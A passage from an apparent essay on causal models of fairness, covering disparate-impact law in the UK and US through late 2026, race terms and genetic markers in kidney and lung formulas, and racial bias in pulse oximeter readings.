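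A claimant may not need to know what the mediator is. The UK Home Office required staff to pass an assessment before promotion, and ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody could explain why, so an auditor who had to label the mediators first could not have started. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. They only had to show that the assessment put the group at a disadvantage, and the employer then had to justify using it.

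**Courts assess whether a practice is necessary.** In the SEPTA case, everyone could agree that fitness was relevant to policing, and the dispute was over the 12-minute limit. A limit of 10 or 15 minutes would produce the same graph, sex → fitness → D, so labelling fitness a legitimate mediator would justify all three limits. A court can accept one and reject another. When the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. An employer might then have to justify a screening program with hundreds of entangled inputs as a whole, and labelling each input as legitimate or not wouldn't establish whether the program is justified.

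**Most path-based definitions have no counterpart to the third step.** Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer can select them by certificate or by a short work sample that costs the same:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Of those selected, able to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 50 | 20 | 56 of 70 |
| Work sample | 38 | 32 | 56 of 70 |

Both methods work equally well, but the gap is 30 points with the certificate and 6 with the work sample. Both pass if sex influences selection only through qualifications and the analyst accepts qualifications as legitimate. An employer who insisted on the certificate would still lose at the third step. The sceptic and the benevolent observer examine one system at a time, so they cannot see that an equally effective method with a smaller gap was available.

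**A fair overall result does not excuse an unfair step.** In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white candidates. The agency then promoted Black candidates who passed at a higher rate than white candidates who passed, so that it promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defence for the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals the exam shut out. Salimi and colleagues' justifiable fairness is closer to this ruling than Di Bello and colleagues' principle, which lets opposing effects cancel.

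### Proxies chosen on purpose

An employer who adopts a neutral requirement in order to exclude a group commits disparate treatment, even though the exclusion runs through a mediator. Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. The same path can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why somebody created it, which the graph does not record. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice left it to the Bulgarian court to decide why the company had singled out the district. If the reason was that its residents were Roma, the discrimination was direct, and no legitimate aim could have justified it.

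In UK law, using a proxy can amount to direct discrimination, even without a bad purpose, if the proxy matches the protected attribute closely enough. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free at its pool, at a time when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

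A pending US case concerns a policy that allegedly uses a proxy to help some groups at another's expense. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, that choose pupils by lottery from those with high enough test scores. Pupils from more affluent schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need higher scores to qualify. A group of parents says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not under-represented relative to the applicant pool. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove discriminatory intent.

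Comparing a group's share of places with its share of applicants can miss a loss caused by a new rule. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new rule reduces its share of a fixed number of places from 45% to 35%. The group is still over-represented, but it loses more than a fifth of its places because of the rule. A causal analysis would compare the new rule with the old one, and the first step of an impact case seems to call for the same comparison.

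The ban on disparate treatment also limits what an employer may do about disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than the others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost an impact case. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by race or sex. If a court regards the screening program as a test, an employer may not use the earlier correction for work experience, which took six points off every man's score.

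### US law in December 2026

Since April 2025 the US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability, but Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provisions in Title VII. In the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), signed on 23 April, President Trump told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any law or regulation, and to review pending cases in employment, housing and credit. He also told the attorney general to begin repealing disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organizations receiving federal money. The Justice Department published the repeal of its own rules in December 2025.

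The Office of Legal Counsel followed on 9 June 2026 with an opinion on Title VII, addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute. The office argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers towards racial quotas, and that disparate-impact law is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, a practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and many common requirements are presumed to be job-related.

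In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, this is a move from the sceptic's default towards the benevolent observer's. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer was supposed to validate a test that had an adverse impact, but under the opinion the test is acceptable unless it looks arbitrary. The list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high-school graduation, one of the two requirements that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the circumstances in *Griggs*, such as segregated jobs and a new test on the day Title VII took effect, created a serious risk that the discrimination was intentional. That suspicion about Duke Power, the employer, is plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted that the company had no such intent and still held it liable.

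Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says only the EEOC. The opinion does not bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Relying on the opinion is therefore risky for employers, and former EEOC leaders have warned them of this, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

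Several agencies have since changed course:

- In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.
- In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The guidance had advised employers to consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved. It had also warned that an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime.
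- On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, who said that discrimination would become harder to prove. The chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the agency can still subpoena such data.

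The Uniform Guidelines may also have been withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* says that the commission approved the withdrawal of their selection standards on 8 December, again by 2–1. NPR's account of that day's vote on workforce data does not mention it. The four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb, and withdrawing the guidelines would not change the three steps, which are in the statute.

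State laws can go further than federal law. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The legislature itself labelled zip code a proxy instead of leaving that choice to an analyst. The executive order directs the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state laws on disparate impact.

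In health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this to tools that support decisions about patients, from paper flowcharts to AI. As issued, the rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them, but it does not ban such inputs.

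The duty to search covers tools that use race directly (the path A → Ŷ), but not tools that use only proxies for it. It therefore does not cover a program that predicts patients' needs from their past medical bills without using race as an input, although the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies. The executive order does not mention section 1557, but its enforcement instruction extends to any regulation that imposes disparate-impact liability. The order does not protect a hospital that gives patients worse care because of their race.

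## When can a biological marker justify a difference between groups?

Doctors sometimes give a biological explanation for treating racial groups differently. One group may more often carry a gene variant, or have more of some protein in the blood, and treatment is chosen based on this marker. If so, the path A → M → D runs through something relevant to the patient's health and looks legitimate. But many medical formulas use the patient's race instead of measuring the marker, on the assumption that the two are correlated.

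### The marker, a stand-in, or both

Suppose that a marker M influences an outcome Y, such as kidney failure, and is more common in one group, so that A → M → Y. A risk score Ŷ can take account of this in three ways:

| Practice | Paths into the score | Two people with the same marker but different races |
|---|---|---|
| Use the marker | A → M → Ŷ | get the same score |
| Use race as a stand-in | A → Ŷ | get different scores |
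| Use both | A → M → Ŷ and A → Ŷ | get different scores |

(Strictly speaking, the race on a form does not cause anyone's genes. Ancestry influences both, so for a genetic marker one could draw A ↔ M. The sceptic's rule would then allow the marker without anyone having to label it legitimate.)

A score that uses race as a stand-in gives every member of a group that group's average risk:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m) · P(M = m | A = a)

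A study of living kidney donors shows how far a group's average risk can be from an individual's. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) reported on 445 Black donors followed for an average of 18.5 years. About 15% had two risk variants of the APOL1 gene. Of these, 14.7% had lost some kidney function, compared with 6.4% of the others. The group average is therefore 0.15 × 14.7% + 0.85 × 6.4% = 7.6%. A doctor who knows only that a candidate is Black would have to quote 7.6% to everyone, which is slightly too high for most candidates and about half the true figure for the rest. A check on Black donors as a whole would miss these errors because the average is correct.

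Using both race and the marker in a risk score makes sense only if race still predicts the outcome among people with the same marker; otherwise the race term drops to zero. But if race does still predict the outcome, the groups differ in something besides the marker, and the score raises a whole group's estimated risk without anyone knowing why. Researchers can therefore fit a model with both to learn whether the marker explains the gap, even if no clinic should use that model on patients.

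### APOL1 and donated kidneys

Everyone inherits two copies of the gene APOL1. *Precision medicine implementation challenges for APOL1 testing in chronic kidney disease* (Giudicelli, De Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes the two variants, G1 and G2, that researchers linked to kidney disease in 2010. G1 makes two small changes to the protein that the gene codes for, and G2 is missing six letters of DNA. Both variants are rare in people of European descent but common in people of African ancestry, probably because they protect against a parasite that causes sleeping sickness.

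About half of African Americans carry at least one risk variant of the APOL1 gene, and 10–15% carry two. One variant adds little or no risk. With two, the odds of a disease that scars the kidney's filters are about 10 times as high, and the odds of kidney failure linked to high blood pressure are about 7 times as high. But around 80% of people with two variants never develop kidney disease. Young (2026) explains in *APOL1 Genotypes and Kidney Failure Risk* that the gene works together with environmental and social factors.

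A transplanted kidney keeps the donor's genes. In 2011, Reeves-Daniel and colleagues reported on 136 kidneys from deceased African American donors. After seven years, half of the kidneys with two APOL1 risk variants were still working, compared with three quarters of the others. *APOL1 risk variants and kidney disease* adds that most of the failed kidneys with two variants showed the kind of damage doctors associate with the gene. Some damage may be present even before the transplant. According to *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation*, biopsies of kidneys with two variants can show 15% fewer of the cells that hold the kidney's filter together.

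The same review concludes that kidneys from donors of African ancestry without risk variants last about as long as anyone else's. It attributes the poorer results of Black donors' kidneys to the variants rather than to race, and most Black donors do not have two of them.

*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* calls the later findings mixed, since one analysis did not find a uniform link between genotype and survival. *Ethnicity matching and outcomes after kidney transplantation in the United Kingdom* found that kidneys from Black donors and from South Asian donors both failed more often, and argues that APOL1 cannot be the reason. This argument is weak for the Black donors, since people of African ancestry in Britain can carry the variants too. It is stronger for the South Asian donors, because there is little evidence that this group has a genetic tendency to kidney failure.

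### The race term in the donor index

Since 2014 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US waiting list, has rated deceased donors' kidneys with the Kidney Donor Risk Index. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Poff, 2024) gives the formula. Each donor characteristic, such as age, diabetes or high blood pressure, adds a number to a sum, and the index is e raised to that sum. It estimates how fast the kidney will fail relative to one from a healthy 40-year-old.

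In the original formula, "African American" added 0.179 to the sum, which multiplied the estimated risk by e^0.179, or about 1.20. No other race changed the result.

The network then ranks each donor against the previous year's donors on a scale from 0 to 100. Kidneys that score above 85 are hard to place. Between March 2021 and March 2023, hospitals left 71% of them unused, compared with 26% of all recovered kidneys. In Poff's example, two donors have identical entries except for race, and the Black donor's kidney scores 13 points higher, which puts it above 85.

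One proposal was to replace race with APOL1 genotype. Researchers tried this on 622 deceased African American donors, whose average index under the old formula was 1.49. With genotype instead of race, the average fell to 1.25 for the 529 donors with no variants or one, and rose to 1.85 for the 93 donors with two. Applied to three donors who differ only in race and genotype, these averages give roughly the following:

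| Donor | Old formula, with race | Neither race nor genotype | Genotype instead of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black, no risk variants or one | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black, two risk variants | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.85 |

The old formula gave the two Black donors the same rating, which was worse than it should have been for one and better than it should have been for the other. Accounting for genotype puts their scores 37 points apart on the 100-point scale.

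The network's Minority Affairs Committee considered APOL1 but decided that too few hospitals could test for it and that the evidence was not yet strong enough. On 17 June 2024 the board approved the formula in the middle column, which uses neither race nor genotype. The new formula also drops hepatitis C, which doctors can now cure. Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, described the change as still awaiting implementation.

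The new formula rates most Black donors' kidneys as the evidence suggests it should. But it rates a kidney with two risk variants even more favourably than the old formula did, and the patient who receives that kidney bears the extra risk. That patient will often be Black, because Black donors' kidneys are more likely to be a tissue match for Black recipients.

Dropping race from a formula can also turn the remaining variables into proxies for it. If high blood pressure is more common among Black donors, refitting the model without race may give blood pressure a larger weight. Miller and colleagues checked for this using 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. No donor variable's weight changed by as much as 10%, so little of race's effect shifted to the other variables. The predictions did not get noticeably worse, although they were already poor. Given two patients, the model correctly picks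 the one whose kidney will fail sooner only about 60% of the time.

An earlier analysis that Poff cites found that removing race would reduce the share of Black donors above 85 points from 31% to 18%, compared with 16% of other donors. The remaining gap must come from the other variables in the formula. Since the scale is a ranking, other donors move up when Black donors move down. Miller and colleagues predict that over four years hospitals would have used about 39 more kidneys from Black donors and 46 fewer from others. The race term gave thousands of donors unfair scores, but removing it will do little to ease the kidney shortage.

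### Does the genotype explain the race term?

Miller and colleagues estimated the race term again on the recent transplants, and it was still 0.15. This means that kidneys from Black donors failed about 16% faster than other kidneys with the same recorded characteristics.

We can check roughly whether APOL1 is enough to account for this. Suppose that 15% of Black donors have two risk variants, that their kidneys fail h times as fast, and that all other Black donors' kidneys do as well as white donors'. The average for Black donors is then about

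1 + 0.15 × (h − 1).

For this to equal 1.16, h has to be about 2.1. The 2011 study estimated 3.8, and Giudicelli and colleagues cite guidelines from 2017 that put h between 2 and 4. Any value in that range would explain almost all of the race term or predict a larger one. But the averages for the 622 donors imply an h of only about 1.5, which explains less than half of it. The genotype is clearly a better guide than race, but these figures don't show that it is the only difference between the groups.

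Some differences in transplant outcomes that seem to come from the kidney may come from the patient who receives it. Divers, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *Employment status at transplant influences ethnic disparities in outcomes*, studied donors who gave one kidney to an African American patient and the other to a white patient. Before any adjustment, the kidneys in African American patients failed about 1.5 times as fast as those in white patients if the donor was African American, and 1.7 times as fast if the donor was white. The donor's genes cannot explain this gap, because the two kidneys in each pair were genetically identical. The recipients' own genes might, but African American recipients had also spent longer on dialysis and less often had private insurance.

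A large US study called APOLLO should give a better estimate of h. It began in 2019 and enrolled Black donors, living and deceased, along with the patients who received their kidneys. The record at NIDDK, the government institute that oversees kidney research, gives May 2026 as the end of data collection, lists no publications, and describes the effect of the donors' and recipients' genotypes as still under study. Because APOLLO enrolled only Black donors, it can compare those with and without two risk variants, but it needs outside data to show whether Black donors without two risk variants do as well as white donors.

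Doctors disagree about how much to do in the meantime. KDIGO (2025), an international body that writes kidney guidelines, found too little evidence to recommend routine testing or screening of whole populations, because there is no established treatment and doctors can't decide what to do from a result alone. The result is more useful for a potential living donor, who can still decide to keep both kidneys. Chi-yuan Hsu, who worked on the UCSF study, compares not testing Black candidates to not measuring their blood pressure, but he doesn't think two variants should automatically rule someone out.

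### Creatinine

The race term in kidney-function tests stood in for a supposed difference in muscle mass, which was even less certain. Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, and the kidneys filter it out of the blood, so a high level suggests that they are filtering slowly. US laboratories widely used two formulas to estimate the filtration rate. If the patient was Black, one multiplied the result by 1.21 and the other by 1.16, because Black participants in the studies behind the formulas had on average more creatinine in their blood at the same filtration rate. This was usually attributed to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was thin, and the laboratories did not measure anyone's muscle.

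The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated filtration rate falls to 20 millilitres per minute. With the smaller multiplier, a blood test that gave a white patient an estimate of 20 gave an otherwise identical Black patient an estimate of 23, so the Black patient had to get sicker before waiting time could start.

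In 2021 a task force of two US kidney societies recommended a new formula that doesn't use race. The transplant network banned the old multiplier in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients the multiplier had delayed and correct their waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had received credit for an average of about two years.

The new formula is not more accurate for everyone. In the data its developers used to test it, it typically put Black people's filtration rate about 4 millilitres too low and everyone else's about 4 too high. An estimate that is too low helps a patient get onto the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or turn away a healthy donor. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, makes the estimates more accurate and the difference between the groups smaller. Measuring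 this second marker therefore made it possible to leave out race with little loss of accuracy.

### Lung function

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out, often in the first second. The doctor compares the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 an international group published separate equations for predicting this amount in different racial groups, with lower normal values for Black people than for white people. In 2022 it published a single set of equations that averages over the groups, and the main US and European lung societies now recommend that set.

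The difficulty is that some of the gap may come from polluted air, dangerous work and poverty. If so, a lower standard for Black patients treats damaged lungs as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, a paper from May 2026, show that the averaged equations also contain an assumption about this. Let L_B and L_W be the normal values that the 2012 equations give for a Black and a white person of the same age, sex and height, and let L be the value from the averaged equations. Then

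φ = (L − L_B) / (L_W − L_B)

is the share of the gap that the new equations in effect blame on harmful conditions. If φ = 0, the whole gap counts as normal, and if φ = 1, none of it does. In a US health survey with 9,878 adults, φ came out at 62% for Black adults. An earlier study had estimated that social conditions account for only 26.3% of the gap. For Asian adults the figures were 39% and 6.6%.

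To see what depends on φ, suppose the normal value is 3.5 litres for a white man and 3.0 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and a doctor investigates anyone below 80% of normal. A Black patient blows 2.6 litres.

| Share of the gap blamed on harmful conditions | Normal value | Patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (2012 equations) | 3.00 litres | 87% |
| 26.3% (estimate from the earlier study) | 3.13 litres | 83% |
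| 62% (averaged equations) | 3.31 litres | 79% |

Only the averaged equations lead to an investigation, but that doesn't make them wrong. The 62% comes from giving each racial group equal weight, and nobody chose it as an estimate of social harm. The 26.3% may well be too low, though, because a survey of adults cannot record everything that harmed their lungs in childhood. The rest of the gap is unexplained, so it can't be assumed to be genetic.

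Adibi and Sadatsafavi also show that we cannot tell which equation is right from how accurately its results predict outcomes. They compared how well results from each equation predicted death within ten years among people with lung disease or at risk of it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the race-specific equations scored 0.60 and the averaged ones 0.64. A deliberately absurd equation, which assigned the same normal value to every adult, scored 0.79. This is probably because lung volume falls with age, so a low result that isn't adjusted for age partly reflects old age.

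The same equation can help Black people in one setting and harm them in another. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency required a race adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers, so that employers would not turn away healthy Black applicants. When the normal value is set higher, a patient gets treatment earlier, but an applicant may lose a job as a firefighter.

### The calculators that kept race

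Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for the risks of chest surgery and the other for the risk of fractures from osteoporosis. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the societies refused because removing race would reduce accuracy by a disproportionate amount, which the societies considered unfair to underserved groups.

The loss can fall mainly on a minority. Suppose that 10% of patients are Black, that 4% of Black patients and 2% of other patients die after an operation, and that nothing else on record explains the difference. A calculator that leaves out race would give every patient a risk of 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%. That is nearly right for most patients but little more than half the true risk for Black patients. A Black patient deciding whether to have the operation would want to know that the risk is 4%.

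This is a good reason to tell patients about the difference, but it doesn't justify the difference. If Black patients die more often because they go to worse hospitals, a surgeon who refuses to operate on them because of the 4% adds to the harm. The calculator can't be used to tell whether the cause is worse hospitals or biology, because race is a proxy for both.

Many patients accept such calculators. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with race as an input, but only 47% were comfortable with postcode. This matters for anyone who plans to replace race with a measure of neighbourhood poverty.

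### Three conditions for a legitimate marker

**The marker has to cause the outcome.** Changing it must change the risk, so that P(Y = 1 | do(M = m)) depends on m. The invented protein that only went along with exposure to a chemical failed this condition, even though it predicted the disease. APOL1 does well here. People have their genes from conception, so later hardship cannot produce the variants, and most of the transplant studies compare African American donors with one another, which removes much of the influence of ancestry. (Creatinine is a different kind of marker. It is a sign of poor kidney function and not a cause, so the question is whether it is good evidence, as with fingerprints in a trial.)

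**It has to predict equally well in each group.** People with the same marker should have the same risk whatever their race:

P(Y = 1 | M = m, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | M = m, A = 1), for every m

Researchers call this sufficiency. If it fails, a score based on the marker alone will be too high for one group or too low for the other, and the obvious repair is a race term, which brings back the direct path. That is how race got into the creatinine formulas. (The equation can also fail because a test is less accurate in one group.)

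For APOL1, the important comparison is between Black and white donors without two risk variants. *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation* reports similar survival when the Black donor has no risk variants, but the British data leave some doubt. The condition is nearly impossible to check among people with two variants, because so few of them are white.

**Deprivation must not have produced the group difference in the marker.** The graph should have no path A → deprivation → M. APOL1 also meets this condition, since its variants became common because of a parasite, not because of anything that happened to African Americans.

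Lung volume is biological and predicts death, but that isn't enough to justify a racial gap in deaths. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that Black and white people with the same lung volume had the same risk of death, which would statistically support the claim that the gap runs through lung volume. But if pollution and poverty reduced one group's lung volume, the path begins with an injustice that shortens lives by damaging people's lungs.

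As with diabetes, a doctor should still use such a marker to choose a treatment. But the doctor should not set a lower standard of normal for the whole group, or conclude from the marker that nobody needs to act on the gap.

Deprivation can also act after the marker, by affecting whether carriers fall ill. Most people with two APOL1 variants stay healthy, and *Collapsing glomerulopathy is likely a major contributing factor for worse allograft survival* suggests that a transplanted kidney with the variants fails after a further injury, or "second hit", sets off the disease. Suppose that 10% of people with two variants fall ill in good living conditions and 30% in bad ones. If Black carriers are more likely than other carriers to live in bad conditions, carriers of different races will have different risks, and the condition about prediction fails. The higher rate of disease among Black people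 would then be partly genetic in origin, but better living conditions would prevent up to two thirds of the cases among carriers who now live in bad ones.

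## What if the marker is measured less accurately in one group?

Even when a marker is a sound reason for a decision, the decisions can be unfair because they rely on a measurement of the marker. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient oxygen should go by how much oxygen is in the patient's blood, but often sees only a reading on a screen, which may be wrong more often for one group than for another.

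### The true value and the reading

Let M be the true value of the marker and R the reading. If the instrument works equally well for everyone, group membership affects the decision only along

A → M → R → D.

If the instrument also responds to something else that differs between the groups, such as skin colour, there is another path:

A → R → D.

The path through M gives one group more treatment because more of its members are ill, whereas the path that skips M makes treatment differ between equally ill people. Both paths run through R, so an analyst who draws a single node called "blood oxygen" and labels it a legitimate mediator also treats the difference caused by measurement error as justified.

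Comparing decisions with readings will not expose the error, because a doctor who goes by the reading alone satisfies parity conditional on R however bad the instrument is. The condition to check is whether people with the same true value get the same readings:

P(R = r | M = m, A = 0) = P(R = r | M = m, A = 1), for every m and r

Psychometricians apply this condition to exam questions, where the answer corresponds to the reading. Checking it requires accurately measuring M for at least some people in each group.

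With such measurements, an analyst can also estimate how much the error affects treatment. Suppose 20% of patients in each group have low oxygen, and the doctor treats exactly those with a low reading. The instrument misses 10% of the low cases in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and gives no false alarms. The doctor then treats 18% of group 0 and 14% of group 1. The whole 4-point gap comes from A → R → D, since the groups are equally ill.

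A test that is equally inaccurate for everyone can still mislead an auditor. Suppose 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 carry a marker, and a doctor with an accurate test treats all the carriers and nobody else. The auditor has only the results of a less accurate test, which is wrong for 10% of people regardless of their group or whether they carry the marker. Among patients who test positive on it, 69% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 carry the marker and were therefore treated. The doctor seems to favour group 1 by 21 percentage points among these patients, although group membership had no direct effect on treatment.

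### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light of two wavelengths through it. Blood absorbs the two differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin in the skin also absorbs some of the light, and readings tend to be higher in people with darker skin. A sample of arterial blood gives a more accurate figure, which researchers treat as the true value.

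The danger is that a reading looks reassuring when the patient's oxygen is low. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarized a study by Sjoding and colleagues of patients with readings between 92% and 96%. At the University of Michigan, the true saturation was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. At a group of other hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

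Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled 15 studies with more than 207,000 hospital patients. Oximeters missed low oxygen in about 9.5% of Black patients and 6.4% of white patients. In comparisons within studies, the rate was 67% higher for Black patients. The rates varied widely between studies, but were almost always higher for Black patients.

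These figures depend partly on how many patients in each group had low oxygen, so they are not quite error rates. They also use race as a stand-in for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. The researchers measured the skin tone of 903 intensive-care patients in England with a spectrophotometer and compared 11,018 readings from five fingertip oximeters with blood samples. The English health service had given Covid patients these models to use at home and advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below.

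At the same true saturation, readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for dark skin than for light skin. But when the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% much more often for dark skin (8% to 62% of the time, depending on the model) than for light skin (1% to 27%).

A small average error can do this because many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that average is 0.75 points too low for light-skinned patients and 0.75 points too high for dark-skinned patients. If the true saturation is 92%, the reading will exceed 94% for 8% of light-skinned patients and 27% of dark-skinned patients.

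The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy would not pick this up. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, which combines the average error with the scatter:

√(average error² + scatter²)

In the example, the root mean square error is √(0.75² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 points for both skin tones. Martin and colleagues tested five real devices and found no clear pattern in this error by skin tone. All five read too low when saturation was high, so the upward shift for dark skin could bring those readings closer to the truth. The devices are less safe for dark-skinned patients because the errors are worst when oxygen is low, not because the devices are clearly less accurate overall.

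*Bias in vital signs?* reports other evidence that fits the graph. Models guessing patients' ethnicity scored 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial measurements, where 0.5 is chance. The oximeter readings therefore contain information about ethnicity beyond what the patients' true oxygen levels explain.

The extra path seems to affect decisions too. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined patients being transferred to intensive care. Oximeter readings were the same across ethnic groups, but non-white patients had less oxygen in their arterial blood. Black and mixed-race patients also took about four more breaths a minute than white patients. We would expect this if doctors transferred everyone at the same reading.

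### Ventilation in two hospital databases

Errors in a reading don't necessarily change treatment if doctors also look at other signs. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the racial difference in invasive ventilation runs through oxygen measurements. In invasive ventilation, a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. The study used the databases eICU, which covers hospitals across the US, and MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston.

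Their graph adapts Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model by splitting the mediators in two:

- A is race, with 0 for white and 1 for Black
- Z contains age, gender and measures of health before intensive care
- W contains measurements after admission, such as temperature, breathing rate and laboratory results
- V contains the oximeter reading, the true saturation and the difference between them
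- D is whether doctors ventilate the patient or, in a separate analysis, for how long

Race can influence treatment directly, through W, through V, or through W and then V. Zhang and colleagues isolate A → V → D with the effect

E[D(1)] − E[D(1, W(1), V(0, W(1)))].

The calculation replaces Black patients' oxygen measurements with those they would have had as white patients with the same other measurements. If no hidden factor links W with V, or either of them with the treatment, the data determine the second term.

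There are two obvious ways to estimate it. One is to fit regressions that predict treatment from the measurements, then average the predictions over the oxygen values of comparable white patients. The other is to take the Black patients' actual treatments and give more weight to patients whose oxygen values are typical of white patients. Zhang and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the regressions and uses the weights to correct them. The remaining bias is roughly a sum of products,

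(error in a regression) × (error in the matching weights),

so two moderate errors produce only a small one, and an error in one part does no harm if the other is right. A few patients can still receive enormous weights. In theory the weights average 1, so the researchers divide them by their actual average, which made the estimates much more stable in simulations.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
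| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Effect on the length of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

Doctors ventilated about two fewer Black patients per thousand in eICU, and five fewer in MIMIC-IV, because of the oxygen measurements. This effect is minimal, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may make good use of other information when deciding whether to ventilate. The effect on time spent on the ventilator is larger, and three times as large in the Boston data (MIMIC-IV) as in the national data (eICU). In both databases, Black patients spent significantly longer on the ventilator when the oxygen reading was between 90% and 95% but was 10 to 20 points above the true saturation.

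It would be wrong to read the 7.4 hours as the cost of a faulty device. V contains the true saturation as well as the reading, so the effect mixes measurement error with real differences in patients' oxygen. Isolating the error would mean leaving each Black patient's true saturation alone and changing only the reading:

E[D(1)] − E[D(1, W(1), M(1), R(0, W(1), M(1)))]

The difference between the databases is also unexplained. Patients in eICU were more severely ill before admission and generally stayed on the ventilator longer. Zhang and colleagues note that the Boston result broadly fits reported racial differences in end-of-life care, which would have little to do with oximeters.

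The minimal effect on ventilation rates does not show that oximeter errors are harmless elsewhere. Doctors in the study had a chance to notice a misleading reading because every patient had at least one arterial blood test, a check that people using fingertip devices at home don't have.

### Spending as a measure of illness

Measurement error can also enter through the outcome that a program learns to predict. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program for allocating health-care resources. The program underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used health-care costs as a proxy for need (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025, *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*).

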